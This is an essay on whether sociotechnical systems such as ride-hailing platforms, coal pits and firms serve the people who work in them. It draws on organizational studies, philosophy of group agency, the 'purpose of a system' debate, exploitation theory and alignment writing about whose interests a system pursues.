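# Does a human-machine system serve the people who are part of it?

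## The claim, and the argument behind it

A human-machine system consists of people and machines that together produce a product or service. Hospitals, tax offices, warehouses and ride-hailing services are examples, and AI systems do part of the work in more and more of them. Because these systems are partly made up of people, it is natural to assume that they serve those people, or at least that they could not work against them for long.

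When a passenger requests a car through a ride-hailing app, software chooses a driver and proposes a fare, and the driver accepts and makes the trip. The driver is part of the dispatch system in the sense that no trip happens without a driver. The driver gets something out of the system, and the company may treat its drivers well, but it is unclear whether being part of the system gives the driver any reason to expect to be treated well.

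### Sociotechnical systems

A human-machine system is usually called a sociotechnical system, meaning people, machines and rules that together produce an outcome none of them would produce alone. The idea came from studies of British coal mining. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981) recalls that the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, began studying the mines in 1949. The state had just nationalized the industry, productivity was lagging behind mechanization, and about a fifth of the workforce was absent on an average day. Mechanized mining had split the work into single-task jobs under coercive supervision. In one Yorkshire seam, though, the miners had organized themselves into groups that swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. These groups had low absence, few accidents and high output. Trist concluded that equipment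 and people should be studied together, because output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit each other.

A later comparison by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, suggests how much the fit can matter. It covered two coal faces in the same seam, at neighboring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of task roles. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single group, split one pay note equally and rotated among tasks and shifts. The men in the 14 groups spent 32% of their time on work outside the main production cycle, compared with 0.5% in the single group. Most of the extra work in the 14 groups came from trouble that one group had made for another, and because the pit paid for that work, the men had little reason to stop causing it.

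| | 14 separate groups | One group, shared pay |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence of all kinds | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |

The researchers warn that this is one pair of faces, and they expected the best faces of the old type to outproduce the worst of the new. The men in the single group had also chosen one another, which may account for part of the gap. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the direction of the gap is harder to dismiss, and it is already evidence against the supposition about systems made of people. Both faces consisted of miners doing the same tasks with the same machines, yet the miners fared much worse on one.

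According to Trist, the National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it was closing uneconomic pits and negotiating full mechanization with the union, and it would not encourage anything that might upset either. A regional board had earlier stopped the research in Yorkshire because it feared losing managerial control. The Durham miners' union sent the findings to its national executive, but the Tavistock heard nothing back. Group autonomy survived in British mining for some time, through changes in pay systems and technology. According to Allsop and Wray in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, it disappeared when full automation brought surveillance systems that made the work visible.

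### Five relations to a system

The miner at the face and the driver in the car are both components. A component is a person whose work the system uses to produce its output. This is only one of the relations in which someone can stand to a system, and at least four others are worth keeping apart from it:

- An owner has a claim on what the system earns and, usually, some power to replace the people who run it.
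- A customer pays for the output and can often take the money elsewhere.
- A member with a vote has a formal share in choosing the leadership or the rules, as in a cooperative, a union or a state.
- A person decided about is on the receiving end of the system's decisions, such as an applicant for a benefit or a borrower whose loan a bank refuses.

One person can stand in several of these relations at once. A driver who takes a ride home on a day off is a customer during that ride. When the company closes the driver's account over a complaint, the driver is a person decided about. A Durham miner in the 1950s was a component of the pit, a union member, very likely a buyer of coal, and a citizen of the state that owned the mines. Even together, these roles gave him very little power to spread a better way of working beyond his own coal face.

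The relations are easy to confuse because a gain through one can hide a loss through another. Suppose our driver owns shares in the company, and their price rises because the company has cut what it pays per trip. The driver has gained as an owner and lost as a component. A driver with enough shares may gain overall, but that would be odd evidence that the system serves its drivers.

### The argument

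People seldom spell out why being part of a system should mean that the system works for you. A version strong enough to be worth testing has four premises:

1. The system cannot run without its people.
2. They take part willingly, so they share its objective.
3. They do its work, so they steer it.
4. A system that its parts join without force, and can steer, serves them.

Therefore the system serves its people.

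A system's objective is, roughly, what it gives up other things to achieve. Serving people means giving their interests some weight in that objective.

The first premise does not support the conclusion on its own. A plantation could not run without its slaves, but it did not serve them. The premises about willingness and steering exclude such cases, and they make the argument attractive when it is applied to employees, contractors or civil servants. They also make it attractive in the more speculative case of humans merging with AI systems, which some people hope would keep humans safe from those systems.

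Two of the premises contain a small inference, marked by the word "so". The first goes from the observation that drivers log on without anyone making them to the conclusion that they share the company's objective. This is doubtful, since a driver may log on because the rent is due. Research on what Uber drivers earn helps to show how much their willingness proves. The step from doing the work to steering it is similar. The driver literally steers the car, but the passenger sets the destination, and the company uses software to choose which passenger the driver hears about. The miners in the self-managing groups steered much more, since they decided who did which job on which shift, but they still did not steer the Coal Board.

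The least obvious premise is the fourth, that a system serves the people inside it if they enter freely and have some control. Someone could accept the rest of the argument but reject this premise, for example because the control is too weak to change the system's goals, or because only a small minority of the people who do the work have it.

### The fallacy of division

A philosopher might want to dismiss the argument more quickly, as a fallacy. The fallacy of division is assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts, as in "The service is thriving, so its drivers are thriving." The fallacy of composition is the reverse, reasoning from the parts to the whole, as in "The drivers want higher fares, so the service aims at higher fares." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* illustrates both with an investigative team. The team may be excellent even though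 some essential members do administrative work and no research, and excellent researchers may make a bad team if they cannot cooperate.

Not all inferences of this shape fail, however. If a chair is white, its legs are white; if a chair is heavy, its lining need not be. The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, point out that both inferences rest on the same unstated premise, that what is true of the whole is true of every part, and they ask for which properties this premise holds. Their answer is that a property has to pass two tests:

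- It must be absolute, meaning that one can establish it without comparing the thing to a standard for its kind. "Wooden" is absolute. "Heavy" is not, because a heavy bag and a heavy plane are heavy by different standards.
- It must not depend on how the parts fit together. "Poisonous" fails here: sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, and table salt, which consists of the two, is edible.

They also give the example of a cabinet, which can be irresolute even when every minister in it is resolute, because the ministers want different things and cannot agree.

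Thriving fails both tests. A company's thriving is measured by revenue or growth, while a driver's is measured by hourly earnings, safety and free evenings. How well people do inside a system also depends heavily on how its parts fit together, as the comparison of the two coal faces suggests. Objectives don't seem to transfer either, for the same reason that resoluteness doesn't in the cabinet example.

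The words "its people" in the first premise can lead to a related mistake. The dispatch system needs drivers as a group, but it could lose any one of them without a passenger noticing. Any bargaining power that comes from being indispensable therefore belongs to the drivers jointly, and a single driver benefits from it only if the drivers can act together. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also give an example of this confusion. An elephant eats more than a mouse, but it does not follow that the world's elephants eat more than its mice.

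An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so a ride-hailing service may still serve its drivers. But the fallacy of division shows that "the system consists of people" is not enough to establish this. The inference needs extra premises, which the four-premise argument tries to supply. If people did share a system's objective and steer it, those facts about its structure could connect the success of the whole to the good of the parts. The premises therefore need testing against actual cases.

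### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew nearly the opposite moral from the fact that people are parts of systems. Near the end of the 1954 revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that when an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", and not as responsible human beings, it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood. He wrote that a person who does the job of a machine part is "in fact an element in the machine", and he counted government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations among such machines. The first edition was blunter. In it, according to Steve Heims's introduction to a later reprint, Wiener criticized organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, and called the book "a protest against this inhuman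 use of human beings".

Wiener took an illustration from W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes for a sum of money, and his son's employer then sends him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener used the story mainly to warn against machines that carry out instructions literally, but he added that a monkey's paw "of skin and bone" is as deadly as one of steel. In other words, an organization made entirely of people can also deliver exactly what someone asked for and harm one of its own workers in doing so.

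Wiener's warning applies only to people whom an organization uses as cogs, and he did not hold that everyone who works in an organization is used this way. A defender of the four-premise argument can reply that people who join an organization freely and steer it are not cogs. But Wiener does rule out inferring that a system treats people humanely from the fact that it has human parts.

### Aligned with whom?

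AI researchers call the question of whether a system pursues the right things "alignment". The word has many definitions, and here it means the degree to which a system pursues what a named person or group wants. The person or group has to be named because alignment is a relation between two things. As Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, anyone who calls a system aligned should therefore say what is aligned and to what. They find at least three incompatible accounts in the research literature. In one, an AI's measurable behavior should match its developers' intentions. In another, AI systems as people actually use them should meet some outside standard of social good. In the third, the goals of very capable future systems should not lead to a takeover. A project that advances one of these can set back another. For example,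 making a model more reliable at its tasks also makes it more capable, which is a setback for anyone worried about capable systems with the wrong goals.

Other authors divide up the parties instead. In *Aligned with whom?*, Korinek and Balwit separate direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which includes its effects on larger groups and on society. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Gabriel and Keeling count four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Neither scheme has a separate category for the people who work inside the system. A ride-hailing driver does not operate the dispatch software in the relevant sense, did not develop it, and uses it only as a warehouse picker uses the scanner that assigns the next task. The driver's interests therefore fall under "society", together with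 those of passengers, pedestrians and rival taxi firms.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes closest to the driver's problem. LaCroix argues that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed, because a system can perform almost perfectly, in full view of everyone, and still favor one group to the detriment of another. The framework comes from economics, where a principal delegates work to an agent who may not act in the principal's interest. In a textbook example, the employer is the principal and the employee is the agent, so most of the theory is about getting the worker to serve the organization. The conclusion of the four-premise argument is the reverse, that the organization is aligned with its agents. Evidence that the dispatch system does what the company or its passengers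 want does not support that conclusion.

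## What it means for a system to have an objective

Whether drivers share a ride-hailing service's objective depends on what "objective" means. It can mean what the designers intended, what the organization declares, what its software optimizes, or the goal that best predicts the system's behavior. For a thermostat, all four are a steady room temperature. In an organization, they can differ so much that someone who shares one has no reason to share another.

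### Four readings

Imagine a ride-hailing service for which each reading gives a different answer:

| Reading | Where to look | What one finds |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | The engineers' early plans | Shorten the passengers' wait |
| Declaration | The company's website | Give drivers flexible work |
| Optimized quantity | The dispatch code | Maximize the expected margin on each trip |
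| Best prediction | Several years of conduct | Win and keep the largest share of each city's trips |

The engineers' intentions explain why the software has the parts it has, but they become outdated as the engineers leave and managers find new uses for the software. Declarations are easier to keep current, but they require little commitment. A company can praise flexibility on its website even if it would pay nothing to make its drivers' hours more flexible.

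The optimized quantity is written in the code and is the most precise of the four, but the dispatch software is only one part of the service. If maximizing the margin on each trip starts to drive passengers to a rival, managers will rewrite the formula. The goal they rewrite it to serve has a better claim to be the service's objective than the formula does.

The fourth reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, a strategy he later called the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his recipe, in which one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. According to his *Precis of the intentional stance*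 (1988), anything that one can predict this way is an intentional system, whatever is inside it. A company can therefore qualify without having a mind in any richer sense. The recipe requires knowing the thing's purpose, which is a problem when the purpose is what one wants to find out. One can instead try several candidate goals and keep the one that predicts best.

Suppose our imagined company cuts fares and pays drivers bonuses wherever a rival is strong, loses money on both, and stops soon after the rival leaves town. If its objective were short waits, we would expect the bonuses to continue, because fewer drivers mean longer waits. If its objective were the margin on each trip, we would not expect it to accept the losses. An objective of gaining market share explains both why it accepted the losses and why it stopped when the rival left. A driver who agrees with everything on the company's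 website shares its declared objective, but the company decides when to end the bonuses based on market share.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organizations, also put behavior ahead of intentions, more bluntly than Dennett. He held that the purpose of a system is what it does. He used the maxim in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and again in a lecture in Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

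One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts slowly between repair shops. This may have saved the company from tying up money in stock, but to Beer, who was waiting to have his car repaired, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but he thought they supported the idea that the observer attributes a purpose to the system. If so, the maxim can't settle what a ride-hailing service is for, since a shareholder and a driver may point to different things it does.

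The blogger Scott Alexander attacked Beer's maxim in 2025 with counterexamples. A cancer hospital may cure two thirds of its patients, but its purpose is not to cure two thirds of them. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry people. Many readers objected, and Alexander (2025) answered them one by one in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the maxim.

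Alexander's best argument is that what a system is trying to do predicts its behavior better than what it achieves. If someone offers the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it will eventually take it. If the cure rate is heading for 70% and someone suggests getting a doctor to relapse into alcoholism so that it falls back to 66%, the hospital will fire that person. We can predict both reactions if we assume that the hospital is trying to cure as many patients as possible, but neither if we assume that it is trying to cure 66%. The argument also applies to systems that keep failing. Alexander notes that Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israel from infiltrating the nuclear program, yet anyone who assumes that it is trying to stop Israel will correctly expect it to question staff and intercept messages.

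The most careful reply is Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...* (2025). Reddy concedes the hospital example, because curing cancer is hard and even an ideal hospital would lose patients. But he finds the maxim useful where an outcome comes from the system's own incentives. For example, a civil service may describe its mission as rapid innovation while rewarding caution and slowness. It could change that outcome by changing its structure, so what it does is a fair guide to its purpose. Reddy also argues that people have goals and systems have purposes. The founders, current leaders and staff may want different things, and it would be odd to identify the system's purpose with "some muddled average of their goals that no individual actually holds".

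Alexander would say that the same civil service has the goal of rapid change but incentives that prevent it. Part of this disagreement is only about the word "purpose". The rest is about whether an avoidable bad result is evidence about a system's objective. Reddy seems right that it is, and Alexander partly agrees. He accepts that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider that it may have another purpose, but he objects to treating this as the only possible explanation.

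He also warns against drawing the system's boundary carelessly. As he understands San Francisco, some groups there build homeless shelters while others fight attempts to force people into them. Both do what they claim to do, and the conflict between them prolongs homelessness. Calling them all a single system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness makes it harder to see why homelessness persists.

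Another reader defended Beer by arguing that an outsider cannot tell which effects of a system someone intended, and should treat it as a black box. Alexander answered with the example of the Biden administration's ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Taken alone, the ban could reflect a wish to slow Chinese AI, a grudge against Nvidia's chief executive, or support for Xi Jinping's campaign against video-game addiction. People rule out the last two by looking at what officials said, who lobbied them and what policymakers were worried about at the time. Declarations and intentions are therefore useful evidence about a system's objective, even though they don't define it.

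### What a system gives up

Leah Libresco Sargeant, a writer and one of Alexander's readers, suggested asking whether a system would readily switch to producing its good results without the bad ones, which comes close to a usable test. She borrowed the idea from the Catholic principle of double effect, which concerns acts with both good and bad results. The cancer hospital would switch, but she thinks that NEPA, the American law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects, would not.

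The test works well for the buses. Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Both the department and the bus system move people and emit carbon dioxide. The bus system would accept a free engine with no emissions, and the department would refuse it.

But free improvements are rare. A cleaner bus usually costs more, and a transit agency that declines to buy it shows only that it puts less weight on clean air than on whatever else the money buys, not that it wants emissions. Cases where two goods conflict and the system has to give one up are more informative, because when the goods don't conflict, every candidate objective predicts the same behavior. On this account, a system's objective is what it gives up other things for.

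We can sometimes put a number on the weight a company gives its drivers' time. Suppose a change to the dispatch software would save drivers five minutes of unpaid waiting per trip and cost the company ten cents per trip. If *v* is the value that the company's decisions place on an hour of drivers' time, the change is worth making when *v* × 5/60 > $0.10, or *v* > $1.20. A company that understands the offer and turns it down values an hour of its drivers' time at no more than $1.20. Accepting a cheaper version would be weaker evidence of how much it values their time, because shorter waits may also keep drivers from leaving for a rival, which benefits the company.

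In the British coal industry, the regional board stopped the research on self-managing miners because it feared losing managerial control. This suggests that it valued control more than any output and safety the research might have brought. The National Coal Board's refusal to spread such groups is harder to interpret. It may have expected full mechanization to yield more coal in the long run, in which case it was giving up output now for more output later. How much it valued the miners' safety is unclear.

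As that case suggests, the test needs a real choice, one that the system knew about and could have made differently. It also needs something that makes the choice, which was Alexander's worry about Sargeant's version. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, staff and donors would agree to that, but the executive would not, and what the charity does is a compromise among them. If the compromise is stable, one can still infer a rate of exchange from it. If it shifts with every change of personnel, the charity may have no settled objective for anyone to share.

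### An objective that none of the parts has

A compromise among members still reflects what the members want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further, arguing that an organized group can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that are not simply those of its members.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) says that an agent represents how things are, encodes how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. His reason is that the best theories in social science explain their behavior by treating them as goal-directed, and if explaining something requires ascribing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has the property. A profit-maximizing firm may even fit the economist's model of a self-interested agent better than any human being does. Crowds of pedestrians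 and workers on strike don't qualify, because the agents in those cases are the individuals. If we can predict a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, List counts that as evidence of agency, but he doesn't think that agency consists in being predictable. He also thinks that members of a group agent can disagree deeply about its direction, as long as explaining what the group does still requires treating it as an agent.

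The claim that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' rests on a problem about voting. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious and the protective measure would work. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the measure, and the third accepts both. Each condition passes by two votes to one, yet two of the three oppose the sacrifice. The group can either vote on the conditions and accept the sacrifice that follows, overriding most of its members, or vote directly on the sacrifice and reject it even though a majority accepts each condition. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and he prefers that groups be consistent as groups where they can.

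With three conditions, the decision can go against everyone. Suppose that a ride-hailing company suspends a driver's account only if a panel of three reviewers makes three findings, each by majority vote:

| | The complaint is true | The alleged conduct would break the rules | A warning would not be enough | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
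| Third reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Panel | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, under the procedure |

The panel makes all three findings, so the driver loses the account, even though every reviewer thinks the driver should keep it. This could not happen with two findings, because any two majorities share at least one member, and that member would favor suspension. With more findings, the margins can be much wider. If ten reviewers consider ten findings and each rejects a different one, every finding passes by nine votes to one, and all ten reviewers still oppose the suspension.

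Better voting rules do not fully remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for logically connected questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views from the members, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question;
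- always produce complete and consistent answers for the group.

Requiring unanimity would save the driver in our example, but it would give up completeness, because the reviewers would agree on the outcome though on none of the findings.

One objection is that people don't have to vote honestly. If the first reviewer foresees the result and votes no on everything, the second and third findings fail, and the driver keeps the account. The outcome then depends on what an individual wanted, and there seems to be no need for a group with attitudes of its own. The evidence for group minds is also thin. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma that found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions and does not settle whether group agents exist.

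Even this modest reading weakens the argument that a system must have the same objectives as its people. The same three opinions lead to suspension under one procedure and to no suspension under another, so we can't predict what the system will do from the reviewers' opinions alone. The outcome also depends on who wrote the form and whether the reviewers are willing to misreport what they believe.

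A single suspension is a decision, not an objective. But if the company uses the form for thousands of cases and reviewers fill it in honestly, the system will sometimes follow the procedure even when that means giving up drivers its own reviewers would keep. By the working test, the system's objective then gives weight to following the procedure, even if no reviewer's does. Sociologists call it goal displacement when officials come to value a rule above its purpose, but the reviewers here need not have changed their values. List describes group agents as AI systems that run on social hardware. Formal theories of agents made up of smaller agents try to work out more generally how the goals of the parts relate to those of the whole.

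### Orders without an objective

Some arrangements of people may have no objective. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished organizations, which people set up for a purpose, from spontaneous orders, which form as people follow general rules while pursuing their own ends. A market is a spontaneous order. It helps buyers and sellers pursue many of their purposes, but Hayek thought it a mistake to ascribe a purpose to the market itself.

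The working test partly supports him, because it is hard to find a case where a market itself, rather than the people trading in it, gives up one thing for another. But under textbook conditions, a competitive market behaves as if it were maximizing the total gains from trade, so someone who takes Dennett's stance could say it has a goal. Even so, nobody chose that goal, and nobody can trade it off against another on the market's behalf.

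Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, are more willing to find goals that nobody set. They hold that mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths. The field never explicitly adopted this goal, but it emerged from the field's history and practice and can be inferred from what the field does. They admit that such attributions may be rather subjective. Still, journals reject elegant and useful papers because of a gap in a proof, which is the sort of sacrifice the working test requires, so mathematics seems a better candidate than the market.

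A ride-hailing company that proposes fares, chooses which driver hears about which passenger and closes accounts is running an organization in Hayek's sense, so it makes sense to ask what the organization is for. If the software only listed offers and left drivers and passengers to agree on prices, it would be largely accurate to call the platform a marketplace, and it would make little sense to ask whether the price of a trip reflects an objective that drivers share.

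### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They call whatever sets the goals the entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them the system, a distinction that the phrase "the system's objective" obscures. Their "system" is therefore narrower than the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

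The entity that sets an objective and the system that pursues it can overlap to any degree. A thermostat has no part in choosing the temperature. In the Apollo program, the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon. The system that pursued it included parts of the government, many companies and, at the peak, up to 400,000 workers. An American machinist who voted in 1960 and later made parts for the moon rocket arguably belonged to both the entity and the system. But that vote was one of almost 69 million, and President Kennedy did not propose the landing until the following year.

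Chin and colleagues' example of a delivery company is closer to the ride-hailing driver's situation. The company sets goals for cost and punctuality, decides the routes, and reaches its goals through a system of trucks, drivers, managers and incentives. Each driver is also an entity on a smaller scale, with goals about how to drive the route and hand over the parcels, and a truck and a journey plan to achieve them. For the company to succeed, the drivers must have certain goals that fit the company's, such as arriving on time and picking the right parcels.

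This requirement is narrow and one-way. The company needs its drivers to want to reach the next stop on time, but they need not care about its market share, and the company need not care whether they get home for dinner. A driver does not join the entity by making many real decisions on the road, because those decisions are about how to reach goals that someone else has set. Similarly, the three reviewers vote on every suspension, but the company decided what they vote on and how their votes combine.

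List's account of responsibility suggests where to look for the people who set the goals. He separates those who authorize what a group does, such as directors, owners and regulators, and those who design the group, such as founders, from those who only contribute to its actions, perhaps without knowing it. Contributors such as drivers can still refuse trips, quit or organize, and the company may change its plans or even its goals in response. But as long as drivers have no part in setting those goals, the company can treat their resistance much like a closed road, as something that makes a goal harder to reach.

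## What it means for a system to serve someone

A person benefits from a system if it leaves them better off, but the system serves them only if its objective gives some weight to their interests. For example, a company that treats its drivers' resistance as just another obstacle to work around may still pay them well. The drivers then benefit from the company, but that doesn't mean it serves them.

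A system can benefit someone without serving them, or the reverse. A café near an airport may do well because ride-hailing drivers wait there between trips, though nobody at the ride-hailing company has thought about the café. A cooperative may put its members first in every decision and still go bankrupt, leaving them worse off than if they had never joined.

### Better off than what?

To say that someone is better off is to compare their situation with some alternative, or baseline. At least four baselines are in common use:

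- **No system:** how the person would have fared if the system had never existed.
- **The outside option:** the best the person could get by leaving now, while the system carries on.
- **A feasible better design:** what the person would get if the same system ran differently, in a way it could afford.
- **A fair share:** what the person ought to get out of the arrangement.

People often confuse what someone would have if they left a system, their outside option, with what they would have if the system had never existed. Suppose a ride-hailing app has put the local taxi firms out of business. A former taxi driver may earn more by driving for the app than by quitting, but still less than if the app had never arrived.

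An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) shows how much the answers can differ. An employer gains $10 from each hour of a worker's labor and could profitably pay $9. The workers need $2 an hour to subsist and have no other options, so the employer pays $3. We can add to the example that the workers used to make $4 an hour farming land that the employer has since bought.

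| Baseline | What the worker would get per hour | Effect of the $3 wage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option | $2 | $1 better off |
| No system | $4 | $1 worse off |
| Fair share, if fairness means splitting the $8 surplus equally | $6 | $3 worse off |
| Feasible better design | $9 | $6 worse off |

All four verdicts are true at once. An employer and a union may agree on every fact even though the employer says that the workers gain from their jobs and the union says that they lose.

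Real cases are harder to judge because nobody observes the baselines directly. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, measured one of them with an experiment. Five Ethiopian firms, including flower growers and makers of shoes and garments, let the researchers assign entry-level jobs by lottery. Of 947 eligible applicants, mostly unemployed women in their early twenties, 304 received a job offer, 285 received a grant of about $300 and some business training, and 358 received neither. The jobs typically paid between $1 and $1.50 a day.

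The third group shows roughly how good the applicants' outside option was. After a year, the people with job offers earned no more than that group and reported more serious health problems, although most who took the jobs had quit within months. The offer therefore seems to have left them worse off than their outside option would have. The grant had raised earnings by about a third. Blattman describes it as a way to simulate what might happen if people had better outside options, and the factory jobs look even worse by that comparison. After five years, the researchers could no longer detect the harm to health or the gain from the grant.

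The trial doesn't show how these women would have fared in an Ethiopia without factories, because the factories were there for all three groups. If factories bid up wages elsewhere, they benefited even the applicants who got nothing from the lottery. Blattman also points out that a large increase in the number of factories could have very different effects from a few extra job offers. So the offers could have been bad for the people who received them even if factories are good for Ethiopian workers.

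Even against a single baseline, whether a system serves someone can depend on where and when one looks. *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?* (Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein, 2025) followed 687 young women looking for work at a new industrial park in Ethiopia, some of whom got help with their applications. Eight months later, the women who got help were earning more than the others. An earlier version of the study, *Short-Run Welfare Impacts of Factory Jobs* (Tefera, Buehren and Goldstein, 2020), put the rise in monthly income at nearly 30% but also found worse health. After four years, most of the effect on income was gone.

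### Fair shares and exploitation

The fair share is the hardest baseline to define, and philosophers have debated it mainly in discussions of exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Alan Wertheimer argued that a person can be exploited without ending up worse off than if there had been no deal. If someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker gains by paying, because she would otherwise die, but she does worse than she would have at a fair price. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation, and the $3 wage may be another example.

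The fairness of a sale can't depend on splitting the gains equally. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9% of the gains from buying the water, so an equal-split standard would imply that she is exploiting the seller. Wertheimer proposed instead that a fair price is what the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could profit from the other's ignorance or desperation.

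The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that pressure and ignorance are not always unfair. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and universities make their living by knowing things that their students don't. Other philosophers look for the unfairness elsewhere:

- Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think that a fair exchange has to meet the basic needs of the people in it. This does not explain how one rich person can cheat another over a yacht.
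- Hillel Steiner thinks that a low wage is exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible, for example by depriving the worker of other jobs. Matt Zwolinski replies that a rescuer who demands a stranded traveler's entire net worth is an exploiter, even if the traveler got stranded through poor planning.
- Nicholas Vrousalis thinks that the wrong is domination, using one's power over people to enrich oneself, and that it need not involve unfairness. Richard Arneson's objection is that people can profit from others' weaknesses without wronging them. A sandwich seller profits from customers' hunger, for instance, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that if the price is fair.

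Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study that found people across the political spectrum understand exploitation as an unjust use of power to get unequal outcomes.

Theorists of exploitation also disagree about how bad it can be when both sides benefit. A clothing company may be free to hire nobody in a poor country. According to the "non-worseness claim", hiring people there on harsh terms can't be worse than staying away if they agree to the terms and gain from them, and nobody else gets hurt. Most theorists doubt the claim, but one can accept it and conclude that staying away is worse than people usually think.

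Exploiting people is different from failing to serve them. A company that pays the competitive wage only because nobody would work for less does not exploit its workers on Wertheimer's account, but it does not serve them either, because it would cut their pay if it could. Another company may give its workers' interests a little weight, but much less than fairness requires. It exploits them and also serves them to a small extent.

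### A weight or a constraint

Suppose a company is choosing between two policies. Policy A yields a profit of 100 and a worker welfare of 10, while policy B yields a profit of 99 and a worker welfare of 50. The workers' outside option is worth 8, so the company must give them a welfare of at least 8 to keep them. Economists call this requirement a participation constraint.

One kind of company maximizes profit subject to the constraint. Both policies keep the workers, so it picks A for the extra unit of profit, at a cost to its workers of 40 units of welfare. Another kind maximizes profit plus *w* times welfare, where *w* is the weight it gives to a unit of welfare. It prefers B when

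99 + 50*w* > 100 + 10*w*, or *w* > 1/40.

The weight doesn't have to be large. A company that values a unit of its workers' welfare at 3% of a unit of profit will choose B, and one that values it at 2% will choose A. Both serve their workers by the definition above, but the second gives their welfare too little weight to change this choice. A company that sees welfare only as a constraint would pick A even if B gave its workers a welfare of 5,000.

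Good treatment alone does not show whether a company gives any weight to its workers' welfare. If the workers' outside option rises from 8 to 30, they will leave under policy A, so even a company that gives their welfare no weight will switch to B. The imagined ride-hailing company behaved this way when it paid bonuses until its rival left town. The drivers still needed the money just as much afterward, but they had fewer other places to work.

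To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the system would change course if a person's interests changed but their willingness to stay did not. Suppose policy A uses a cheap solvent, and the company learns that the solvent causes kidney disease decades later. A's true value to the workers is now –30, but they don't know this, so they still value it at 10 and stay. A company that only has to keep its workers will stick with A. A company that gives their welfare a weight of 1/60, which was too small to matter before, will now switch, because 80 units of welfare at that weight count for more than one unit of profit.

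A company could also switch because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, or because sick workers would get less done. A fair test has to hold these factors constant as well, which is difficult outside a thought experiment. The result also depends on the size of the change, since a company that gives very little weight to its workers' welfare may sensibly ignore a minor one.

Some companies set a minimum standard for how they treat workers, for instance by refusing to use any carcinogen even where the law allows it and the workers would put up with it. Such a company serves its workers in a limited way, because it gives up profit for their sake when the standard requires it, but not to improve conditions beyond that. If the law imposes the standard, giving up profit to meet it is not evidence that the company serves its workers.

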